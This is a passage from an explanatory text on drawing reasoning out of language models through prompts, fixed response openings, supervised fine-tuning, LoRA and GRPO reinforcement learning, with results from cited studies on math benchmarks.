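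This is good evidence that those models were not exact Bayesian learners on this kind of data. It is weaker evidence against task inference, because order usually matters in ordinary text. Even a perfect predictor of web pages might expect the hundredth item in a list to differ from the fifty-first.

Later work mostly treats the Bayesian account as an approximation and measures the departures from it. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that models update in roughly the right way but discount older evidence. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that each extra example adds less than the one before:

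log odds = b + γN^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, b is the log odds before the first one, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α is how quickly the value of further examples declines. With α = 0, the formula gives the translation case above. With α = 0.5, three examples count as only √3, or about 1.7, and raise the probability of translation to 64%. Reaching 93% would take nine examples. The formula closely matched the average behaviour of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fits single prompts less well.

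A separate line of work asks models to state their probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally broke Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning, and came much closer to following it when they could reason and run code. This shows what a model can calculate when asked, but it may use a different process to settle on a task while reading a prompt.

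Small models can use examples either to learn a new task or to recognize a familiar one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained Transformers on sequences of coloured balls drawn from a fixed set of urns. A model could memorize the urns and work out which one was in use, or it could count the balls of each colour drawn so far, which also works for urns that weren't in the training data. Models memorized when trained on few urns and counted when trained on many. With an intermediate number, they counted at first and switched to memorizing later in training. A weighted mix of the two strategies predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly.

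There is some evidence of the same division inside language models. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies one group of attention heads that recognizes the task and another that helps find the right answer within it. Removing the first group stopped the model from recognizing the task, while removing the second mainly lowered its accuracy. Induction heads seem to belong to the first group. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports that small models trained on random sequences have activations that represent the probability of each possible task. For word problems, which are common in training text, examples probably serve mainly to identify the task.

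### Prompting for written steps

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning before its answer. The prompt can include examples with worked solutions, or an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Researchers introduced both forms in 2022.

Writing out the steps lets the model spread Beth's arithmetic over many tokens instead of doing it all while predicting one. The prompt makes a step-by-step solution more likely than a bare answer. In terms of task inference, a worked example is evidence that the text is a textbook with full solutions rather than an answer key.

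A study from October 2026 found that prompt openings with almost no meaning can work better than instructions and examples. This complicates the natural assumption that instructions and examples work because the model understands them.

### Fixing the first two tokens

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) examines how the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model answers problems from MATH-500, a subset of the MATH test. Half of its correct answers began with a period and a blank line, compared with 14% of its wrong ones. The period completed the last sentence of the prompt, and the next word was nearly always "Okay".

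To test whether the opening itself mattered, they supplied it and let the model write the rest. The probability of a response splits into two parts:

p(opening, rest | prompt) = p(opening | prompt) × p(rest | prompt, opening)

Fixing the opening removes the first factor and leaves the second unchanged. Using one token for the period and blank line and another for "Okay" raised accuracy from 42% to 78% on MATH-500 and from 45% to 86% on GSM8K. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 75% on MATH-500. Qwen3-14B did best with "Alright" and a comma, which raised its MATH-500 score from 72% to 87%.

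One of the problems is to find how many students a school has if 834 of them, or two-thirds, take music. When the response began with "Answer", the Olmo model wrote 1002 and stopped. When it began with "Okay", the model wrote 335 tokens of working and reached the correct answer, 1,251.

The low starting scores are partly due to the prompt. It already asked for a "step by step" solution, but the model often continued writing the instructions or gave an answer without any working. Gan and Isola had measured 78.5% on GSM8K for the same base model with a different set-up. The 41-point gain was therefore measured against one poor prompt, and a better prompt would have left less room for improvement.

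Wang and colleagues found their openings without using any correct answers. The search had three steps:

1. List the 20 openings of up to two tokens that the model is most likely to produce, averaged over 100 practice problems.
2. Sample 16 responses with each opening to each of 30 problems.
3. Choose the opening whose final answers agree most, as measured by entropy.

The entropy is 0 bits if all 16 answers to a problem are the same, and 1 bit if they split evenly between two answers. The average was 1.46 bits without a fixed opening and 0.44 bits with the chosen opening. When the researchers later tested 500 openings against the answer key, the chosen one came within 1.1 points of the best.

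Agreement among responses is only a proxy for accuracy, because a model can repeat the same mistake. The search failed on Llama-3.1-8B, where the opening with the most agreement was the end-of-text token, because responses with no answer all count as agreeing. None of the openings the researchers tried with the same prompt raised that model's accuracy above 2%.

### Ruling out longer answers

The "Okay" opening also made responses longer, from about 4,800 tokens on average to 6,700. Longer answers give a model more room to calculate and check, so length alone might explain the improvement. Several results count against this:

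- Some openings produced responses twice as long as those with "Okay", but scored below the model with no fixed opening.
- Ten random openings all lengthened the responses, and the best of them scored 47%.
- When the researchers cut every response off at the same length, "Okay" still did better at any limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.
- Starting with "To" roughly halved the typical response length and still raised accuracy to 57%.

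Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote could also recover the gain, but less efficiently. Without the opening, the Olmo model needed nine responses per problem, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match one response with the opening.

The opening has to come early to help. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, but inserting it at the start of a later paragraph gave 23 to 30%, which was worse than inserting nothing. The earlier text may have already made the model likely to continue with another kind of answer.

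### The same openings after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning on mathematics made these openings much more common. In Wang and colleagues' training runs, the probability of opening with "Okay" rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in the Olmo model, and the probability of opening with "Alright" and a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen3-14B. The models' predictions before and after this training differed most at the first two tokens and were similar after that, given the same preceding text.

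The researchers then let one model begin each response and the other finish it:

| Model that wrote the opening | Model that wrote the rest | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | Reinforcement-trained | 43.7% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Reinforcement-trained | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement-trained | Base | 77.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the opening. This is strong evidence about these runs, in which developers trained a base model directly and mostly on mathematics, but it does not establish what reinforcement learning adds in longer or more varied training.

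### Replacing "okay" with "chicken"

"Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning texts in Olmo 3's mid-training data, though the word has no obvious connection with algebra. To test whether its association with reasoning texts causes its effect, Wang and colleagues repeated part of the mid-training on edited text. All the runs started from the same pretrained model and used the same 10 billion tokens in the same order.

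In one version, the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" everywhere. In another, they also changed the label "Question:" to "Okay," in a large set of short questions and answers. MATH-500 scores, in per cent, were:

| Mid-training text | No fixed opening | "Okay" | "Chicken" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" replaced with "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| The same, with "Okay," also placed before questions | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

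With the original text, a response that began with "Chicken" tended to turn into a problem about chicken nuggets. After the first edit, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the given problem. It still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in ordinary sentences. After the second edit, "Okay" led the model to write a new question instead of a solution.

Opening with "okay" still improved accuracy after the word was removed from the mid-training text. It had also improved accuracy before mid-training began, so the model must have learned some of the association from its pretraining text. Removing the word made the model very unlikely to produce it unprompted, but "okay" became useless as an opening only when it was paired with something else.

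The scores are low because the runs used a tenth of the usual mid-training text. When the researchers made the first edit to all 100 billion tokens, the "Chicken" opening reached 77%, compared with 18% for the unedited model. The edits had similar effects on SmolLM3, and when the researchers used "alright" and "duck" instead of "okay" and "chicken". Accuracy also rose when the researchers did not set an opening. The edited models began more responses with a solution, but the researchers did not establish why.

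These results fit the idea of task inference. An opening word is evidence about what kind of document the model is continuing, and the strength of that evidence depends on where the word appeared in training. The model's activations are consistent with this. They became more similar to its activations on reasoning texts after "Okay", and to its activations on mathematical explanations after "To". Phrases about checking appeared in 97% of the responses after "Okay" but only 5% after "To".

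### What this means for "think step by step"

Wang and colleagues similarly replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout the mid-training text. They then prompted models with either "Think step by step" or "Think duck duck goose." The model trained on the original text scored 12% on MATH-500 with the first prompt and 6% with the second. The model trained on the edited text scored 15% with the first and 17% with the second.

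An instruction's effect therefore depends on the text that surrounded its words in training. The model may still respond to meaning. A phrase that takes over all the uses of "step by step" could acquire its meaning, just as readers would learn that "duck" meant salt if every cookbook used the word that way. The scores were also low, and "step by step" kept working, perhaps because the model had learned it in pretraining.

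The best wording for one model may therefore not suit another. An automatic prompt optimizer with access to the correct answers chose to begin the Olmo model's responses with "Let's analyze the problem carefully." This phrase makes more sense as advice than "Okay", but it scored 67% on MATH-500, 11 points lower. Developers who control the training text could also choose a phrase in advance and pair it with the behaviour they want it to trigger.

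### An order for trying prompts

A developer with a base model and a set of word problems can start with an instruction, since it takes only a minute to write. The developer should state the task, ask for written steps and specify exactly where the final answer goes. The developer can then read about 20 responses to see whether the model is attempting the problems.

The next thing to try is a few worked examples in the desired format. On MATH-500, four examples raised Llama-3.1-8B from 0.5% to 18.7%, when no opening had helped. Models are sensitive to the order of examples, so it is worth testing more than one order. Examples don't always help, though. The Olmo model scored 39% with the four examples and 42% with an instruction.

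Fixed openings come last because they require control over the start of the model's response and finding a good one takes more computing. Testing 20 openings on 30 problems, with 16 samples each, takes 9,600 responses. The gain also depends on the rest of the prompt. After the four examples, the opening "Okay," raised the Olmo model to 67.5%, still 10 points below its score with the instruction and the opening. SmolLM3 gained 31 points from its best opening after the instruction, but almost nothing after the examples. Openings make little difference to models that have had extensive post-training. The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 went from 92.1% to 93.7%.

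The developer should retest the best-performing prompt on problems that weren't used to choose it. An opening can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request, so the developer should test it on more than mathematics.

### Telling poor elicitation from missing ability

Comparing one attempt with many, before and after a change of prompt, helps to show why a model fails. Wang and colleagues report both for GSM8K and for AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems:

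| Model and test | Pass@1, no opening | Pass@1, best opening | Pass@16, no opening | Pass@16, best opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, GSM8K | 45.1% | 85.9% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B, GSM8K | 7.6% | 68.0% | 54.6% | 95.7% |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME 2024 | 12.0% | 23.3% | 51.9% | 56.6% |
| SmolLM3-3B, AIME 2024 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 5.9% | 9.0% |

The Olmo model's trouble with GSM8K was almost entirely one of elicitation. It could already solve 97% of the problems within 16 attempts, and the opening made it solve them far more reliably. SmolLM3 looked much weaker on the same test, but a new opening raised its pass@16 by 41 points. A low pass@k under a single prompt is therefore not enough to show that an ability is missing. On AIME, SmolLM3 failed nearly every problem regardless of the opening or the number of attempts, which is much better evidence that it lacked the ability.

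Elicitation is probably the problem if the model's wrong answers continue the instructions, invent a different question or give a number with no working, or if its score changes by tens of points when the prompt is reworded. With the first prompt, 94% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses contained no answer that the checker could find, so its score of 0.5% was a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

When the ability itself is missing, the model attempts the right task and writes out its steps, but goes wrong at the same kind of step under every prompt. The developer can then test that step separately. If a model sets up Beth's problem correctly but can't multiply 8 by 12 even when that is the whole question, a different opening word is unlikely to help.

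## Fine-tuning on examples

A model that makes the same kind of mistake under every prompt probably needs different weights. The simplest way to change them is supervised fine-tuning on examples of the answers a developer wants. A few hundred examples can greatly change how a model answers. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how much fine-tuning adds to what the model can do.

### The same loss on chosen answers

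Supervised fine-tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, but developers usually compute it only on the answer. Suppose Beth's cookie problem takes 60 tokens and its solution takes 40. Pretraining on a web page containing both would train the model to predict all 100 tokens. Fine-tuning computes the loss on only the 40 solution tokens, so it trains the model to solve problems but not to write them.

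When an example conversation contains several model replies, the developer can train the model on all of them or only on the last. If some of a tutoring company's examples include an early reply that gives the answer away, training on every reply would teach the model to repeat that mistake.

Fine-tuning also makes smaller updates to the weights. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is typically 10 to 100 times lower than in pretraining, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). For OLMo 2, the peak rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in fine-tuning. Lower rates suit fine-tuning's smaller batches and narrower range of text, and help preserve what the model has already learned.

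### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning is supervised fine-tuning on a broad collection of requests and responses. It teaches a base model to answer a question instead of continuing the text in some other way, such as by adding more questions. Researchers began by rewriting existing datasets for many tasks as instructions so they could train one model on all of them.

Every example follows the same layout, called a chat template. Special markers show where the developer's standing instructions, the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. When someone uses the finished model, the software adds the marker that opens a reply, and the model continues from there, still predicting the next token. This marker works much like the opening "Okay" in Olmo 3, except that developers chose it deliberately and trained the model on it consistently.

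Fine-tuning changes a model's behavior quickly. In a teaching exercise from Lambert, a base model with 1 billion parameters rambles and repeats the prompt before fine-tuning. After a few hundred updates, it gives short answers and then stops.

### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a correction to each weight matrix:

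W′ = W + AB

If W has d rows and k columns, A has d rows and r columns, and B has r rows and k columns. The rank, r, is a small number that the developer chooses. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns:

| Method | Numbers to train for this matrix |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 4,096 × 8 + 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 4,096 + 4,096 = 8,192 |

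At rank 8, the developer trains about 0.4% as many numbers. The correction can still change all 16.8 million weights, but not independently. At rank 1, for example, every row of the correction is a multiple of the same row.

Because adapters are small, a company can keep many of them in memory alongside one copy of the model. The tutoring company could use one adapter for giving pupils hints and another for writing full solutions for teachers.

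### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA* that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis and argued that, if it is right, a fairly small set of examples should be enough for this later training.

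"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether a pretrained model can learn to respond well to users from a small set of examples. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Most examples came from question-and-answer sites and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote 200 of the answers themselves. People compared the model's responses with those of other systems on 300 prompts. They judged the model's responses at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time.

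This was impressive for 1,000 examples. But many of the prompts asked for things like advice or trip plans, where readers may care about style as much as accuracy. In a word problem like the one about Beth's cookies, a pleasant tone doesn't make up for a wrong answer.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore used tests with checkable answers. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, up to 10,000 where a dataset was large enough. Scores in mathematics, programming and questions that require several steps kept rising, roughly as a power law:

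score ∝ D^(1/b)

D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If doubling the examples from 500 to 1,000 raised a score from 40% to 44%, a factor of 1.1, the next doubling should raise it to about 48%. The pattern must eventually break down because no score can exceed 100%.

Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of mistake. Improvements in formatting levelled off after about 100 examples, while mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling.

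The choice of examples mattered as much as the number. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model scored 14.7% on GSM8K after fine-tuning on Zhou and colleagues' 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 GSM8K problems. But when GPT-4o compared the two fine-tuned models' responses to the test problems, it picked the response from the lower-scoring model 84.4% of the time and the one from the higher-scoring model 0.24% of the time. A developer who relied on such comparisons would have chosen the model that was much worse at arithmetic.

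Lambert also rejects the hypothesis, but agrees with the elicitation view that post-training mostly draws out what the base model already contains. Lambert objects that "superficial" understates the result. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics can lead a base model to write out long reasoning and score higher on many other tests. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert adds that the elicitation view will probably hold only for lighter post-training, since the developers of the strongest models now use far more compute for post-training.

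### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a useful change to the weights can be. Even at rank 1, LoRA requires about 3 million trained numbers for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses far fewer:

W′ = W + US(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, S and V come from the original matrix and describe the few directions in which it acts most strongly. The P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many or all of the model's weight matrices can share.

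They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning on GSM8K's training problems. The test scores were:

| Numbers trained | Reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes at two bytes each, far too little to store a method for solving word problems. The model must already have had nearly everything it needed to solve them.

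Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning needs more capacity than reinforcement learning because the model has to reproduce every word of an example, whether or not the word matters to the solution. When only the right answer is rewarded, the model can use any wording. With four attempts at a problem, right-or-wrong rewards carry at most four bits of information. The comparison is not quite even, because reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts while fine-tuning used answers from elsewhere. The researchers note that fine-tuning on the model's own outputs might work differently.

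The 15-point gain probably also includes some improvement in formatting. In the paper's experiments with harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, according to another team's evaluation, and training 13 numbers raised the score to only 91.8%. On MATH-500, it raised the score more, from 64.6% to 74.6%, while full training reached 78.2%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well, and Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining.

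The Qwen model had already been instruction-tuned, so this experiment can't show that pretraining taught it to solve word problems. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measurements of task complexity are better evidence, because they started from pretrained checkpoints. They found a similar result for translation, where a program of about 500 bytes raised the smaller Olmo 3 model's English-to-French score from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU.

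The 2026 evidence therefore supports one half of the superficial alignment hypothesis. On these tasks, pretraining supplies most of what a model needs, and a very small addition can bring much of it out. The evidence doesn't show that a small set of examples is enough to reach the best score. Morris and colleagues went through all 7,500 GSM8K training problems three times to find their 13 numbers. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted the length of each finished program but not the work of finding it. Raghavendra and colleagues can be right that more examples keep helping, even if the resulting change to the model is tiny.

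Rising scores also don't prove that fine-tuning created a new ability, since it may only have made the model more reliable at something it could already do occasionally. Sampling many answers from the base model would help show whether it already had the ability.

### Looking inside fine-tuned models

Researchers can also learn what fine-tuning does by examining a network before and after it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did this with small models whose original abilities they knew. In one experiment, they built a model that counted one letter in a string, then fine-tuned it to count another.

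Suppose the first letter is "a", the second is "b", and every fine-tuning example has exactly two more b's than a's. The model can get every example right by counting the a's, as before, and adding two. It will then fail on a string with three a's and nine b's, because it will answer five.

Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning often made only a minimal addition to the model, which they call a wrapper. Removing a few weights or neurons could restore the original behaviour. When a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost an ability, a little more training on the original kind of data quickly revived it. The team found supporting evidence in language models trained on simple children's stories.

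This is a problem for anyone who uses fine-tuning to suppress an ability. A model fine-tuned to give hints instead of answers might revert after further training on something that seems unrelated. The experiments used small models and mostly artificial tasks, so they don't show how often this happens in large ones. The counting example also shows why a developer should test a fine-tuned model on problems that break the patterns in its training examples.

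*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) examines entity tracking in language models, such as remembering that the cookies are in the red box and the apples are in the blue one. Models fine-tuned on mathematics were much better at this than the original model, but they used mostly the same circuit, or group of connected components. In both the original and fine-tuned models, the circuit worked by tracking the position of the right item in the text.

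The researchers also ran the fine-tuned models using only the components in the original model's circuit. These partial models did better than the whole original model, mostly because they handled positional information more accurately.

Both studies fit the idea that fine-tuning tends to reuse what the model has already learned. But they covered cases where the model started with a relevant ability, so they provide less evidence about what happens when it has none.

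### How many examples, and whose

A developer who only wants a consistent format can start with about 100 examples. One who wants better accuracy on word problems can fine-tune on 500, 1,000 and 2,000 problems and use the trend to decide whether more are worth the cost. For a general assistant, Lambert suggests around 1 million prompts, after which the returns diminish quickly. The same rough figure appears in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, which also discusses a mathematics dataset that kept improving scores up to 14.3 million examples, though most of the gains came early.

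New facts are harder to teach through fine-tuning. In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, Yang (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small, specialized collection of documents as a very data-inefficient way to add knowledge. Yang proposes generating a larger, more varied set of texts from the documents and training on those.

The example answers can come from people, a stronger model or the model itself. Soon after ChatGPT's release in 2022, sets of about 10,000 human-written examples gave some of the best results, but Lambert reports that large sets of generated examples now work best for most tasks. The model's own correct answers to word problems are easy to collect because a program can check them. But these answers can't demonstrate a step that the model never gets right, so a model that can't multiply 8 by 12 needs examples from another source.

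The quality of the examples matters, whatever their source. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 forum answers, once with answers filtered for quality and style and once with unfiltered ones. Filtering raised the average helpfulness rating by half a point on a six-point scale. They also got better results from varied questions than from a uniform set of how-to articles. Fine-tuning on narrow examples can sometimes make a model misbehave on unrelated requests.

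### Choosing a checkpoint for reinforcement learning

If fine-tuning is the last stage, the developer can stop when the score on held-out problems stops improving. Loss may be a poor guide to when to stop. Zhou and colleagues found that a lower loss on held-out text didn't mean better responses, so they chose among checkpoints by reading the answers to 50 prompts.

The fine-tuned checkpoint with the best score may not be the best starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, then trained them with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Training a Mistral model on the same examples up to eight times gave better scores than training on them twice, but worse results after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning greatly improved a small Qwen3 base model's score,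 but after reinforcement learning the model did worse than it would have without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning only on the shortest solutions raised scores faster than fine-tuning on a random selection, but led to lower final scores. Short solutions resembled what the model already wrote, so it learned them easily but probably gained less from them.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises when a model starts to memorize its training set. The other is pass@64. It makes sense that this would help, because their reinforcement learning method makes no progress on a problem unless at least one attempt succeeds. They measured how well each predictor ranked the fine-tuned models by their final scores, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship:

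| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Score after fine-tuning | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss column has gaps because there is no shared held-out set for fairly comparing models trained on different kinds of solutions. The study covered only mathematics and one method of reinforcement learning, so the same predictors may not work as well for other tasks.

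A developer can first discard any checkpoint that has both a lower score and a higher held-out loss than another checkpoint, then rank the rest by pass@64. For a fixed amount of fine-tuning, Kang and colleagues usually got better results by training twice on half of the examples than once on all of them.

If pass@64 is close to zero, reinforcement learning may have no correct solutions to reinforce, even when the model has all the component skills. Qu found this with three small language models on artificial tasks that required combining simple operations. Some checkpoints could carry out every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during reinforcement learning, so they didn't improve. Fine-tuning on a modest number of examples showing how to combine the operations was enough for reinforcement learning to produce large gains.

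## Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks needs problems and a program that checks the model's answers, but not the example solutions that fine-tuning needs. It often raises scores in mathematics and programming by a large margin. Researchers disagree about whether this training can give a model new abilities or only makes the model do consistently what it could already do occasionally.

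### How GRPO turns attempts into an update

Most experiments on this question use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model makes a small group of attempts at one problem. Each attempt gets a reward r, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

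Aᵢ is the advantage of attempt i. Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative advantage, with a limit on how much one update can change these probabilities.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at Beth's cookie problem and only one reaches the correct answer, 6. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If three of the four are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of only 0.58, so a correct attempt has more influence on training when correct attempts are rare.

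If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean. All the advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all four succeed. When a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both a success and a failure is:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

For groups of eight attempts, this gives:

| Chance of solving the problem in one attempt | Chance that the group teaches the model anything |
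|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 8% |

A problem that the model solves once in 10,000 attempts gives a signal in only about one group in 1,250.

The reward also applies to the whole attempt, so a solution with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same advantage as a sound one. When an attempt fails, training makes its correct steps less likely along with the mistake.

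### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for amplification. It compares base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters to versions trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one test, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

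During training, the model's average score rose, but the share of problems it could solve within 256 attempts fell. Training made it more reliable on some problems and less able to solve others.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the GSM8K problems that each model got right in fewer than 5% of its attempts. Each model had 25 such problems. The base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25, and the trained model to 23. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of tests. By contrast, fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions widened the range of problems that a model could solve.

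*Echo Chamber* (2025) describes models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters that were pretrained on controlled mixtures of mathematical text and question-and-answer datasets. Reinforcement learning amplified one pattern of output from the mixture and suppressed the others. That could explain why a model stops solving some problems after this training, since a suppressed method may have been the only one that worked on them.

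Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled 64 answers to each problem from the original model, which solved all 29 at least once. However, its average success rate on these problems was 23.5% per attempt, so the result provides little evidence about problems that a base model almost never solves.

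Much of the early gain in their other experiments came from formatting. A correct answer scored zero unless the model put it inside a marker. After brief training on GSM8K, one model's score rose by 23 points under this rule, but by only 5 points when the researchers accepted answers in any format.

Training for longer did more. After 2,000 further updates, another model's format-free score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues also compared training with prompting:

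| Condition | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning, no examples in the prompt | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Before reinforcement learning, a few examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| After reinforcement learning, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |

A few examples recovered nearly all of the gain on the grade-school problems in GSM8K but only about a third of it on the harder MATH-500. "Amplification" therefore describes the GSM8K result well but leaves more of the MATH-500 gain unexplained.

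### What amplification changes

The simplest kind of amplification would make likely responses even more likely. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this without training the base model. They sampled as though they had raised the probability of every response to the fourth power, so a response that had been twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely. This improved MATH-500 scores by 2 to 4 points but did not consistently improve scores on AIME competition problems.

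They next let the base model, Qwen3-4B, write most of each answer and borrow tokens from a version trained with GRPO. At each position, they compared the two models' top choices. If the choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions, they used the trained model's token. Everywhere else, the base model sampled as usual. The average scores for one attempt at 120 AIME problems were:

| How the answer was written | Score |
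|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same opening, with the base model's own top choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagreed | 18.4% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% |

The borrowed tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. On MATH-500, a fixed opening had been enough to match a reinforcement-trained Olmo 3 model, but here the opening accounted for only 35% of the gain, less than the later choices did.

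About three-quarters of the replacements in a sample of successful answers were ordinary changes of wording. A few started a recheck of earlier work. In one answer, the base model had reached a total of 809, and the trained model's next word was "Wait", followed by a check for double counting. But forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of positions lowered its score to 4.5%. The trained model seems to have learned when a check is useful, which a simple rule can't reproduce.

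Only 4% of tokens were borrowed, but each one alters everything that follows. Answers with borrowed tokens were almost twice as long as the base model's and more varied than the trained model's. They solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. The lead over the base model could be chance, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison doesn't show that training created solutions the base model could never produce.

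### Learning to combine skills

To show that reinforcement learning can create an ability, researchers need a task that could not have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented 25 functions that change strings of letters and gave them meaningless names such as "func_16". If one function doubles the last letter and another reverses the string, applying both in that order turns "cat" into "catt" and then "ttac".

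They first taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model each function separately, by fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions. The model saw the function definitions while writing those solutions but not during fine-tuning, so it had to memorize what each name meant. They then trained the model with GRPO on problems that combined two functions, and tested it on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

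Accuracy rose from about 5% to 30% on problems with three functions and from 1% to 15% on problems with four, although the training problems had at most two. Reinforcement learning on only single functions brought accuracy on those to about 90%, but accuracy on problems with three or more stayed near zero.

The training method also mattered. When the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions to the same two-function problems, it solved 15% of new two-function problems and at most 2.6% of three-function problems. With reinforcement learning, it solved 64% of the two-function problems and 27% of the three-function problems. GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, also learns from failed attempts, which may partly explain the difference.

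The skill of combining also transferred to the number puzzle Countdown. A model that already knew the puzzle's basic operations reached 35% on harder versions after practising combinations only on strings. Yuan and colleagues argue that studies such as Yue's missed this kind of learning because they used tests on which base models already did well given enough attempts. On the hardest string problems, where the starting model almost never succeeded even with many attempts, reinforcement learning raised pass@k substantially.

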